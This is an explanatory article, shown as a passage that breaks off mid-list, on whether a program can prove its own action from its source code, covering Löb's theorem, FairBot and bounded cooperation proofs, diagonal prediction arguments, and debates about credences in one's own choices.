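# Can an agent prove what it will do from its own source code?

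## What is being asked, and the logic it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions. Its textbook models place the agent outside the situation it acts on. Since about 2009, a small group of logicians, philosophers and programmers, many of them writing on the forum LessWrong or at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has worked with a different model. Their agent is a computer program that is part of the world it acts on. It has access to its own source code, reasons by formal proof, and must choose one action from a list. The code determines what the program will do, so the agent ought to be able to work out its own choice. Writers on the problem disagree about whether it can, and about what would happen to the choice if it did.

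### Two programs

Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) presents a compact form of the model with two deterministic programs. `agent()` returns a number that encodes an action, and `world()` calls `agent()` and returns a payoff. The agent can read the source code of both programs. Neither uses randomness or outside input, so every fact about the situation follows from that code.

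His example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone, and nothing if it foresaw that the player would also take an open box holding a thousand. With action 1 for the closed box alone and action 2 for both boxes, the problem becomes a few lines of code:

```
def world():
    closed_box = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
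    open_box   = 1000    if agent() == 2 else 0
    return closed_box + open_box
```

The line that fills the closed box is the prediction: the predictor runs the same program as the player.

Slepnev's agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if `agent()` returns A, then `world()` returns U". It then returns the A paired with the largest U it found. In Newcomb's problem, it proves that action 1 yields 1,000,000 and action 2 yields 1,000, so it returns 1. Both facts follow from the code of `world()` alone. The agent never has to establish which action it will take, although it can read its own code.

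Whether an agent can prove what it will do involves three separate questions. The first is whether a proof of "`agent()` returns 1" exists at all, regardless of its length or who finds it. The second is whether the agent can find such a proof while it is still deliberating, within the time and proof length that its program allows. A proof may exist that the agent can't find within those limits. The third is how finding the proof would affect the decision. Depending on how its designer wrote it, the program may ignore the proof, act in line with it or do the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

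### How a program can contain its own description

There is an obvious worry about the phrase "has access to its own source code". If a program holds a complete copy of its own text, the copy must hold a copy, and so on without end. The way out is to store only part of the text and let the program rebuild the rest. An English instruction shows the trick:

*Write out the following text, then write it out again in quotation marks: "Write out the following text, then write it out again in quotation marks:"*

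The instruction quotes only half of itself, but following it produces the whole instruction. Programmers call a program that reproduces itself this way a quine. Kleene's recursion theorem extends the method. For any task a program can perform on source code, some program performs that task on its own source code. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of its environment, uses quining to let the agent's code and the universe's code refer to each other.

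Arithmetic has a counterpart. Kurt Gödel showed how to assign a number to every formula and every proof, so that statements about formulas become statements about numbers. For any property A that arithmetic can express, the diagonal lemma then gives a sentence D for which the system proves "D if and only if the number of D has property A". People often read D as a claim that D itself has the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against relying on that reading, because the lemma guarantees only that the two sides are true or false together. This equivalence is enough for proofs about programs.

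### Proof systems, and programs that stop

A proof system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A machine can check any such list. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has a few axioms about zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication, plus mathematical induction.

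A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness implies consistency, but the converse fails. Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes, *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, give an example in which the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is added to PA. If PA is consistent, the enlarged system is also consistent, as Gödel's second theorem will show, but its new axiom is false.

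About one kind of fact PA is as reliable as anyone could wish. Suppose a program stops after some number of steps and returns 1. Encode the state of the machine at each step as a number. The passage from one state to the next is then a simple arithmetical relation, which PA can verify for any two given numbers. Write down the starting state, verify each step in turn, and the last line reads "the program returns 1". Schwarz states the general fact behind this: whether a given program halts with a given output after a given number of steps is a question that a machine can decide, and even a system much weaker than PA proves the right answer. So if `agent()` halts and returns 1, PA proves that it does. If PA is consistent, it does not also prove that `agent()` returns 2. (For programs that run forever there is no such guarantee; this is a consequence of Turing's halting problem.)

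This shows that a proof exists, at least for an agent that halts and takes no outside input, but the proof is much less useful to an agent that is still deliberating. It is a transcript of the agent's whole run, including its search for proofs. If the agent checks every proof up to a million symbols long, the transcript is far longer than a million symbols, so the agent never checks it. To learn its action before it acts, the agent would need a shorter proof in which it reasons about the search without replaying it.

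### What a system can prove about its own proofs

Reasoning about a search for proofs means proving things about provability, so the notation must separate two ideas. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, distinguishes "⊢ P" from "□P". "⊢ P" is a statement made from outside the system that PA has a proof of P. "□P" is a sentence of arithmetic, usable in PA's own proofs, which states that some number encodes a PA proof of P. If ⊥ denotes a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then "PA is consistent" is written ¬□⊥, meaning that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction.

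Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns that sentence. No consistent system with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency:

*If PA is consistent, then ⊬ ¬□⊥.*

Despite the theorem, mathematicians can have good grounds for believing that PA is consistent, and a stronger system can prove it. The theorem matters for the agent in Newcomb's problem because a short argument that this agent returns 1 relies on PA being consistent. Suppose the agent returned 2. Then its search must have found a proof that action 2 brings at least a million. PA also proves that action 2 brings a thousand, and together these refute "`agent()` returns 2". But the agent, by supposition, halts and returns 2, so PA proves that too, and PA is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the agent returns 1. An onlooker who trusts PA can therefore conclude that the agent returns 1. Readers who worked through the reasoning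 in the comments on Slepnev's post saw that the agent cannot conclude this, because it would have to prove the consistency of PA using only PA.

The restriction applies even to trivial programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) discusses DefectBot, a program whose only instruction is to defect. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that "DefectBot cooperates" is unprovable in PA, because a system that proved even one falsehood to be unprovable within it would have proved its own consistency.

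Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 is more general. For any statement P one might expect PA to prove □P → P, "if P is provable, then P". Anyone who trusts PA accepts every sentence of that form. Löb showed that PA proves such a sentence only when it already proves P outright:

*If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.*

PA also proves a version of Löb's theorem about itself, □(□P → P) → □P. Substituting ⊥ for P gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, since □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥. Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008) that a system asserting its own soundness becomes inconsistent.

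The proof needs three facts about □:

- If ⊢ P, then ⊢ □P. Given a proof, PA can check it line by line; *Löb’s Lemma*, a forum post on an easier route to the theorem, explains the rule in this way.
- ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Two proofs, laid end to end, make a third.
- ⊢ □P → □□P. PA can prove the first fact about itself.

Schwarz introduces the argument through a joke proof that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, Santa Claus exists". Assume S is true. Then what it states holds, so Santa Claus exists. That reasoning has established "if S is true, Santa Claus exists", which is S. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true", which arithmetic cannot define for its own sentences, with "provable", which it can:

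1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence S for which ⊢ S ↔ (□S → P).
2. Suppose S is provable. Then □S → P is provable too, and so is □S, by the third fact. Put together, they make P provable. PA can carry out this reasoning, so ⊢ □S → □P.
3. The theorem assumes ⊢ □P → P. Chained to step 2, this gives ⊢ □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so ⊢ S, and by the first fact ⊢ □S.
5. Steps 3 and 4 give ⊢ P.

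The argument uses the assumption only at step 3. Without it, the argument gets only as far as □P, which is why the reasoning that makes the naive notion of truth inconsistent does not do the same to arithmetic.

Barasz and colleagues apply Löb's theorem to a program called FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it finds a PA proof that the opponent will cooperate with it; otherwise it defects. FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, although mutual defection might seem just as coherent because each program's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P has a proof, the search will find it and FairBot will cooperate. PA can verify this from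 the code, so ⊢ □P → P, and by Löb's theorem ⊢ P. Each program's search therefore finds a proof of P, and both cooperate.

Because the opponent is a copy, P is also a statement about FairBot's own action. FairBot proves what it will do before it does it, and the proof is self-fulfilling, in that it is correct because FairBot acts on finding it. FairBot needs only the general fact that a search of this kind finds a proof if there is one, so it doesn't have to replay the search. The symmetry between cooperating and defecting breaks because the code makes FairBot cooperate if it finds a proof.

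As described, FairBot may search forever, but Barasz and colleagues note that a version limited to proofs up to length N also cooperates with itself if N is large enough. Levine lists finding an explicit bound on N, for one standard proof system, as an open problem. He also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked the cooperation proofs in the proof assistant Lean 4. The bounded version therefore shows that some agents can prove what they will do before they do it. It gives no reason to think that an arbitrary agent can, since FairBot's code has exactly the form that Löb's theorem requires.

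MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the theorem. LaVictoire thought the theorem was important to this research for the same reason, that it is the basic pattern of self-reference that appears once an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

### Asking about actions that will not happen

These results matter to decision theorists because an agent that compares options has to consider what would happen if it took actions it will not take, which is all of them but one. In 2009, Anna Salamon described this puzzle for procedures that list the actions an agent "could" take, estimate the payoff each "would" bring, and pick the best. Humans and chess programs do something similar. But if a deterministic machine running such a procedure is going to take action a₁, it is impossible for it to take a₂. An agent that models itself as part of the physical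 world then has to avoid concluding that the laws of physics would break if it took a₂. Salamon wanted to know why such payoff estimates are useful, and which meaning of "would" makes them useful.

The puzzle gets worse when an agent can prove its own action. In the logic that PA uses, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Once an agent has proved that it returns 1, it can therefore prove both that returning 2 would bring a fortune and that returning 2 would bring nothing. Using probabilities doesn't help, because the probability of a payoff given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is zero divided by zero for an action the agent is certain not to take. Slepnev's agent avoids this problem in Newcomb's problem because its search finds the two useful implications but no proof of its own action.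 A small change in design is enough to remove that protection. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent with a similar design takes 5 dollars when it could have had 10, because it has proved that taking the 10 would bring it nothing.

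## The view that an agent can prove its actions by reading its code

Some writers hold that a program can often prove what it will do by reading its own source code, without running the part that makes the choice. The claim came up in a 2010 argument on LessWrong, after one participant asserted that no AI can predict its own decisions in detail because, even with its source code, it has to run the code to learn the result. Others answered with two short programs.

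### Two programs and what each can prove

The first program, in outline, is this:

```
1  def decide(environment):
2      if is_under_water(environment):
3          return SELF_DESTRUCT
4      return complicated_choice(environment)
```

Line 4 stands for all of the agent's intelligence. It may be random and too complex for anyone to analyse. Lines 2 and 3 are simple. If the test on line 2 comes out true, the program stops at line 3 and never runs line 4. The agent can therefore prove, without knowing anything about `complicated_choice`, that `decide` returns SELF_DESTRUCT in every environment where `is_under_water` returns true.

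The proof assumes that the test on line 2 returns an answer and that the agent does not rewrite its own code before it falls in the water. The converse does not hold. An agent that learned it was about to self-destruct could not infer that it was under water, because line 4 might also return SELF_DESTRUCT.

A critic could still object that the program predicts a special case and leaves the real decision alone. The second program predicts its whole decision. Its author wrote it in C, and it comes to this:

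```
1  study_own_source()
2  i = 0
3  while i < M:
4      j = 0
5      while j < M: j = j + 1
6      i = i + 1
7  if i > 2: return DEFECT
8  return COOPERATE
```

M is one less than the largest whole number that the machine's integer type can hold. With 64-bit integers M is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so the addition on line 5 happens about 3.4 × 10³⁸ times. At a billion additions a second, the program would take some 10²² years to reach line 7. The routine on line 1 can get there much sooner by reasoning about the code:

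- Line 1: the routine has to show that it halts, produces no output and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. This is a claim about the routine itself, but an easy one if the routine has a fixed time limit.
- Lines 4 and 5: j climbs from zero in steps of one, so the inner loop ends when j reaches M. The loop never changes i.
- Lines 2, 3 and 6: i climbs in the same way, so the outer loop also ends, and it leaves i equal to M.
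- Lines 7 and 8: M is greater than 2, so the program returns DEFECT and never reaches line 8.

The length of this proof hardly depends on M, because one induction covers all the passes through a loop. Optimising compilers make the same inference when they replace a counting loop with its final value. The example also counters a weaker objection from the same discussion, that self-prediction might be possible but could hardly be faster than running the code. The example's author admitted that the exercise was rather pointless and offered it only to show that it can be done.

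### Kinds of provable fact

The first program can prove only that it will respond to a condition in a fixed way. The proof covers one action, in circumstances that may never arise, and does not establish what else the agent will do.

Suppose line 4 of the same program now passes its result through a filter that replaces SELF_DESTRUCT with "do nothing". The agent can then prove that it self-destructs only under water, although it still can't predict what it will do on dry land. Such limits on its behavior are probably the most useful thing for an agent to prove. One participant in the 2010 discussion argued that an agent would gain in negotiations if it could prove from its source that its promises bind it and that it cannot change them. Another observed that an AI could study its own module for factoring integers and swap in a faster one, even if it couldn't predict the module's output for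 a given number.

The looping program proves its final choice, which is the hardest kind of fact to prove because the proof must account for every step that could affect the output. The proof is easy here only because the program takes no input and its author kept the arithmetic trivial. No method of proving a final choice works for all programs, and an agent that responds to inputs it has not yet received faces a further difficulty.

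### Proving cooperation with a copy

FairBot is a better test, because its action depends on what another reasoning program will do. When FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, the statement it tries to prove about its opponent is also about its own action, and Löb's theorem shows that it is provable. Barasz and colleagues credit the argument to an unpublished draft by Slepnev.

They also regard the exact match between the players as a logical accident, and they give a second proof that does without it. Take two FairBots that may differ in their code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so:

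1. ⊢ □A → B, and ⊢ □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. With step 1, this gives ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ A and B.

FairBot searches only for a proof about its opponent's action, but the argument that this search will succeed also establishes what FairBot will do. The opponent can be a FairBot written in another programming language, and it can search for proofs in a different formal system if the two systems share a suitable common core.

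### The same result with a limited search

A program that has to act must stop searching for proofs at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes a FairBot that checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. Most people wrongly expect two such programs to defect against each other, because cooperation seems to require the first to prove that the second proves that the first proves, and so on, and no finite proof has room for the whole chain. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked either got the answer wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for the right one. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that about 95% of roughly 100 computer science graduate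 students and faculty predicted that the search would run out without finding a proof.

If k is large enough, FairBot's search finds a proof that its copy cooperates. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and p(k) for "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". From FairBot's code, the system can prove □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k. Critch's version of Löb's theorem turns this into a proof of p(k) for every k above some threshold, provided the search limit grows fast enough. Suppose that whenever a statement has a proof of n characters, the system can prove in at most E(n) characters that such a proof exists. The search limit must then eventually outgrow E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch allows the limit to be any suitable function of k, and for FairBot it is k itself.

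The proof follows Löb's, with a running count of characters:

1. Choose a smaller limit m that also increases with k. It must grow faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(m) stays well below k. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence S(k) with ⊢ S(k) ↔ (□ₘS(k) → p(k)).
2. Suppose S(k) has a proof of at most m characters. The system can prove that fact in about E(m) characters. Together the two proofs yield p(k), and their total length is below k once k is large. So ⊢ □ₘS(k) → □ₖp(k).
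3. The code adds ⊢ □ₖp(k) → p(k). Hence ⊢ □ₘS(k) → p(k), which is equivalent to S(k).
4. These steps treat k as a variable, so they form a single proof of fixed length that covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k means writing that number down, which takes about log k characters. The result fits within m, so □ₘS(k) holds, and step 3 gives p(k).

A limited search is enough because, in step 4, the program needs only a few characters beyond the general proof to state its own limit. The condition on E excludes some cases. If each extra character doubled the work of checking, E(log k) would already be about as large as k, and step 2 would fail.

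Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different limits. The result holds if each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within its limit, that its opponent cooperates. Each limit must allow for the length of the opponent's code. Critch calls such programs fair.

Levine lists how large k must be as an open problem, and speed is another issue. Checking all strings in alphabetical order would take time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search, so a program that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two such programs could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer, but leave demonstrating this as an open problem.

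### A machine-checked version

Critch thought it reasonable to expect that the work of checking a proof grows in proportion to its length, and Critch and colleagues assumed that it does. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replaced this assumption with a theorem about one system, PA with two extra constants for the two actions. They proved that the work is at most a degree-16 polynomial in the number of symbols in the proof. This bound is much weaker than proportional growth, but it is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log k. Leaving constants aside, k overtakes the sixteenth power of its base-2 logarithm at about 3 × 10³². The theorem therefore settles what happens for large k but offers little guidance about searches that a computer could complete.

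They carried out the work in Lean 4, whose core program checks every step. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, with 96,000 of the lines devoted to the bound on the resources that checking requires. Language models wrote most of the code over about two months, using definitions and an architecture that the human authors designed. Because Lean checks the proofs, it doesn't matter who wrote them. Readers still have to trust that the definitions capture the intended programs, and the authors identify ten definitions that the whole result depends on.

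The formalisation confirms that FairBot with a search limit cooperates with its copy for all large k. It also resolves a question that Critch and colleagues left open about FairBot's mirror image, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which defects if it proves that its opponent will defect and otherwise cooperates. They conjectured that FairBot defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. The natural argument, that mirror-image programs must take opposite actions, was incomplete because exchanging the two actions in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues completed it by designing their proof system so that exchanging the constants for the two actions turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The programs must then take opposite actions, and since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot is the one that defects.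 The result holds at every k, but only for a proof system with this symmetry.

They studied twelve programs in all, which make 78 pairings, counting each program's pairing with a copy of itself. They worked out the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its own search limit, that some other search fails.

This gap matters for self-knowledge because an agent often acts because a search has failed. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program called AntiBot, which looks for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects. Finding such a proof would make AntiBot cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false, and a sound system has no proofs of false statements. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects, but no proof that it defects fits within k symbols. A longer proof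 exists, since the search is finite and a long enough proof can go through every step of it.

FairBot without a search limit also cannot prove all of its own actions in PA. It can prove that it cooperates with a copy of itself. It defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, so FairBot cannot prove in PA that it will defect. Barasz and colleagues prove that it defects by adding to PA the axiom that PA is consistent.

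Duclaux and colleagues also tested whether programs that act on such proofs would do well in a population of other programs. They simulated populations made up of eight programs, including the limited FairBot, CUPOD, DefectBot and one that always cooperates. Each player got 2 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other lost 1. Programs with above-average scores became more common over time. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and FairBot survived in every one. Two of the undecided pairings affect these runs, and assuming the opposite outcome for both reduced the number of populations that ended in full cooperation to 959.

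In a further experiment, each program received only a probability distribution over its opponent's identity. It cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with reached a threshold. With the threshold at 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection when this information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, and a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 48%. Programs that demanded certainty needed complete information. These results were calculated from a table of outcomes, most of them proved as theorems. No program in the experiments searched for a proof, because exhaustive searches of this size are impractical.

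### Why the proof does no harm

FairBot finds a proof that it will cooperate, and it cooperates. Its designer wrote it to act in line with the proof, so finding the proof cannot make the proof false. FairBot also does not evaluate what would happen if it defected, so trivially true conditionals about actions it will not take do not affect its choice.

Critch argues that a FairBot cannot gain by defecting against another FairBot at the last moment. Critch imagines two FairBots on separate computers in separate rooms, about to print their answers at the same moment. What the second prints has no causal effect on the first, so it appears that the second could print "defect" and take the higher payoff. But the first cooperates only because it has proved that the second does, and a program that defected at the last moment would be a different program, about which no such proof exists.

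A self-fulfilling proof can nevertheless lead to a bad result. Critch and colleagues describe four rules, each of which looks for a different proof about the opponent:

| Program | What it tries to prove | If it succeeds | If it fails | Result against a copy, for large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot with limit k | The opponent cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD | The opponent defects | Defect | Cooperate | Both defect |
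| CIMCIC | If I cooperate, the opponent cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID | If I cooperate, the opponent defects | Defect | Cooperate | Both defect |

CUPOD defects against its own copy, even though it seems more generous than FairBot. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. A proof that CUPOD defects against its copy would make it defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. FairBot's proof of cooperation follows from the same theorem, and the designer's rule determines which action the proof brings about.

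DIMCID shows how a statement about an agent's own action can mislead it. It is meant to defect first against opponents that would exploit its cooperation. Critch and colleagues posed its match against a program that always cooperates as an easy exercise, and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against that program and, once k is large enough, against any other. If DIMCID has a proof that it defects, then "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" follows trivially, because its first half is false. DIMCID acts on that conditional and defects. So a proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, whatever the opponent. As a result, DIMCID misses the mutual cooperation it could have had with FairBot. The mistake resembles the one in the five-and-ten problem. FairBot avoids it because its rule contains no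 "if I cooperate".

### Whether these are decisions

The two programs did not persuade the participant who started the 2010 argument. He replied that an agent that self-destructs under water does not decide to do so, but merely knows that it will happen, as a person knows that he will die if something crushes his brain. He argued that code simple enough for the agent to predict produces reflexes, and that an intelligent decision must come from code the agent cannot predict.

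The critic's opponents objected that he was protecting the claim by redefining its terms. In decision theory, any code that leads from inputs to an action is part of the agent's decision procedure, however simple it is. When one of them asked for a proof that transparent code never makes intelligent decisions, he answered that none was possible because intelligence has no mathematical definition, which leaves his principle without support. The principle also fits badly with ordinary choices. One participant knew he would sell his shoes for a million dollars, and the sale would still be his choice. The critic accepted the example but separated "choosing", which a person can foresee, from "deciding", in which the person starts out not knowing the outcome. This distinction makes it true by definition that nobody can foresee a decision.

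The reply does describe the two programs fairly, though, since neither weighs anything in the part that the agent analyses. FairBot is harder to dismiss because no line of its code fixes the outcome. It cooperates with some opponents and defects against others, and it has to reason about each. Its behaviour is also not transparent in the critic's sense, given how many specialists mispredicted it. But FairBot does not compare payoffs. Critch and colleagues, who apply the same idea to human institutions, write that most of the work of reaching cooperation lies in adopting a policy of cooperating once the other side's cooperation is known. Someone weighed the costs and benefits when choosing FairBot's rule, and the running program proves only how that rule applies to its current opponent.

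## The view that an agent learns its decision only by making it

The 2010 claim that an agent has to run its code to learn its decision is false for the looping program, but a theorem supports it as a claim about programs in general. Some philosophers have reached a similar conclusion about deliberation by asking what odds a person would accept on a choice she has not yet made.

### A program that does the opposite

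Suppose a programmer has written `predict`, which reads the source code of any program and reports what that program will return, or reports that it will run forever. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a second programmer can write an agent that applies `predict` to its own source:

```
def contrary():
    if predict(CONTRARY_SOURCE) == 1:
        return 2
    return 1
```

The agent returns 2 if `predict` reports 1, and returns 1 if it reports anything else, so any report is wrong. If `predict` never reports anything, it has also failed. So no program correctly predicts every program. Alan Turing used a similar argument to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Vladimir_Nesov (2012) retells the proof as a contest between a "Universal Predictor" and an agent that simulates it to act contrary to its prediction.

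The argument applies to self-knowledge because `predict` can be the agent's own self-analysis routine. Any general method that agents use to predict their own actions fails on an agent that consults it and then does the opposite of the prediction.

But the argument chooses the agent after the predictor is fixed. It shows that every predictor gets some agent wrong, and it doesn't follow that some agent defeats every predictor. If `predict` outputs any prediction about `contrary`, another program can run `predict` and correctly output the opposite. The argument also doesn't rule out a proof of what the agent will do. If `contrary` returns 2, PA proves that it does, because PA proves the output of every program that halts.

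An agent can also defy proofs about its own action. It goes through all PA proofs in order of length until it finds one that it returns 1 or one that it returns 2, then returns the other number. If it found a proof that it returns 1, it would return 2. PA would prove that as well, so PA would be inconsistent. The same argument applies to a proof that it returns 2. So if PA is consistent, the agent finds neither proof and searches forever. AntiBot avoids this because its search has a limit. For agents that do act, Vladimir_Nesov concludes that since a proof of the decision exists anyway, a designer can only hope that the agent won't find it before deciding. The diagonal rule uses defiance to keep the agent from finding such a proof too early.

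### Whether predicting can be quicker than deciding

Turing's argument sets no time limit, but real decisions have deadlines. A dog that has not fled by a certain point has to fight. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) therefore considers "deciders" that answer Yes or No to a problem, and counts silence at the deadline as a No. One program can predict all of these deciders, as *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes in summarising Lloyd's argument. It can run the decider until the deadline and report the result. Lloyd's theorem is about how long such a program must take.

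1. Number all the deciders and all the problems. Let f(d, k) be the answer that decider d gives to problem k within T steps, where T depends on the lengths of d and k.
2. Suppose some program also computes f within T steps.
3. Define a decider g that, given problem k, computes f(k, k) and gives the opposite answer. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so g meets the deadline too.
4. Since g is a decider, it has a number. On the problem with that same number, g gives the opposite of f(g, g). But f(g, g) is by definition the answer that g gives. This is a contradiction, so no program computes f within T steps.

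Lloyd takes the method from Hartmanis and Stearns, who showed in 1965 that a program can compute g in time at most proportional to T². The predictor is therefore possible, though slow.

Lloyd's theorem shows that a method that works for all deciders must sometimes take longer than the decider does. It sets no minimum time for a method suited to one particular decider. It therefore doesn't prove his broader conclusion, that a decider cannot know her decision beforehand "without effectively simulating the entire decision-making process", which takes at least as much effort as deciding. The looping program is a counterexample to that conclusion.

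Lloyd himself allows milder exceptions. He accepts that many decisions are predictable, although no procedure can tell in advance which ones, and that better and better algorithms can fail less and less often. He also recalls reading the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant, convinced that he might order anything, while his wife knew he would order the chiles rellenos as he always did. The theorem does not rule out his noticing the pattern too.

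Part of the claim about speed still holds, and it matters to an agent that searches for proofs. Such an agent needs a way to work out its action faster than by running its own code, and no method provides one for every agent. Whether a given agent has such a shortcut depends on its code.

### Predictions that reach the agent

The idea that self-reference limits prediction is older than this work on programs. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that prediction has limits even in classical physics, and suggested that paradoxes like Gödel's can stop a system from predicting its own behaviour. In 1960 Donald MacKay located free choice in a kind of logical indeterminacy. Lloyd presents his results as a precise version of both suggestions. In 1965 Michael Scriven described an agent that has the same information as its predictor, repeats the predictor's calculation and does the opposite of what was predicted.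 That started a debate about whether the agent or the predictor could calculate faster.

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a prediction problem that more computing speed cannot solve. She imagines a deterministic box, easy to build, with a red light and a green light. It flashes red if someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, and green if the prediction is red. A predictor that must feed its prediction to the box fails, however much information it has about the past and however long it can compute. An onlooker who keeps quiet can predict the flash, because once she hears the predictor announce green, she knows the box will flash red. The predictor's announcement is one of the causes of the flash, so to predict the flash it must predict its announcement and then revise it, without end.

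She finds Lloyd's argument peculiar for this reason. If an agent could simulate its decision instantly, the result would be one more piece of information available to the decision, and the agent could act against it. Solving the halting problem would not change that. Her objection is sound for an agent inclined to defy its predictions. But if an agent ignores its predictions, the computation needed to make them is a real obstacle, and this is the subject of Lloyd's theorem.

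With two actions, an agent can respond to an announced prediction in only four ways:

| Agent's response | If told "1" | If told "2" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always does 1 | 1 | 1 | "1" |
| Always does 2 | 2 | 2 | "2" |
| Goes along with the prediction | 1 | 2 | Both |
| Defies the prediction | 2 | 1 | None |

A correct announcement of what an agent will do is impossible only if the agent would defy any announcement. The looping program's self-analysis has no effect on its output, so it belongs with the agents that always do the same thing. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its copy cooperates, which is why such a proof can exist.

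If an agent goes along with its predictions, either prediction it could announce would be correct. Ismael compares such an agent to an oracle asked, "What answer is about to appear on your display?" Whatever the oracle displays is true, so evidence cannot guide its answer, and it is free to display whichever answer has the effects it prefers. She regards a decision as a self-fulfilling prediction of this sort. A person can settle what she will decide by deciding, even though other people may struggle to guess it.

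This is the best case for the claim that fully predicting one's choice amounts to making it. The participant in the 2010 argument held the claim without restriction. He thought that an AI running code that could predict its decision would experience deciding at that moment, and that the later output would be only the external result. One of his opponents replied that an AI would be wrong to date its decision to the moment of analysis.

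The two sides had no way to settle what an AI would experience, but the view that an agent learns its decision only by making it can be tested without mentioning experience, by removing the self-prediction from the program and seeing whether its action changes. The looping program defects with or without its self-analysis, so the analysis was only a forecast. Without its search for proofs, FairBot has no basis for cooperating, so finding the proof is part of making its choice. The view is true only of agents whose actions depend on their predictions.

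### Odds on one's own choice

The philosophical argument concerns credences, the probabilities an agent assigns to statements. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn held that someone who is still choosing between two acts cannot think it 70% likely that she will choose the first. Levi coined the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguished two versions of this view. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent does not assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of her options, and the strong thesis is that she assigns them no probabilities at all. Both theses concern the choice she is making now, and Levi does not object to credences about what she will choose next year.

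Both men link credence to betting. If a ticket pays 200 when it rains, and a person is equally willing to buy or sell it for 90, her betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and that number measures her credence. Spohn objects that this method fails when the bet is on her own act.

Suppose act A is worth 10 to her and act B is worth 8. With no bets on offer she would do A. A bookmaker then offers a ticket that costs 1 and pays 4 if she does B. Buying it and doing B brings 8 + 4 − 1 = 11, which is better than A. So she should buy the ticket and do B. Other tickets on B give these results:

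| Price | Payout if she does B | Price ÷ payout | Net gain | Value of B with the ticket | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 11 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 8.75 | No |
| 97 | 100 | 0.97 | 3 | 11 | Yes |

The first two tickets have the same odds, yet she buys only one of them. She also buys the third at odds that would suit someone almost certain of B. She buys whenever the net gain exceeds 2, the gap between A and B. The odds do not affect her choice, so they do not measure any belief about what she will do.

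Levi's argument uses a bet on A, the better act. Let the ticket pay 4 if she does A, and let its price be P. She now has four options:

- Buy the ticket and do A, for 10 + 4 − P.
- Do A without the ticket, for 10.
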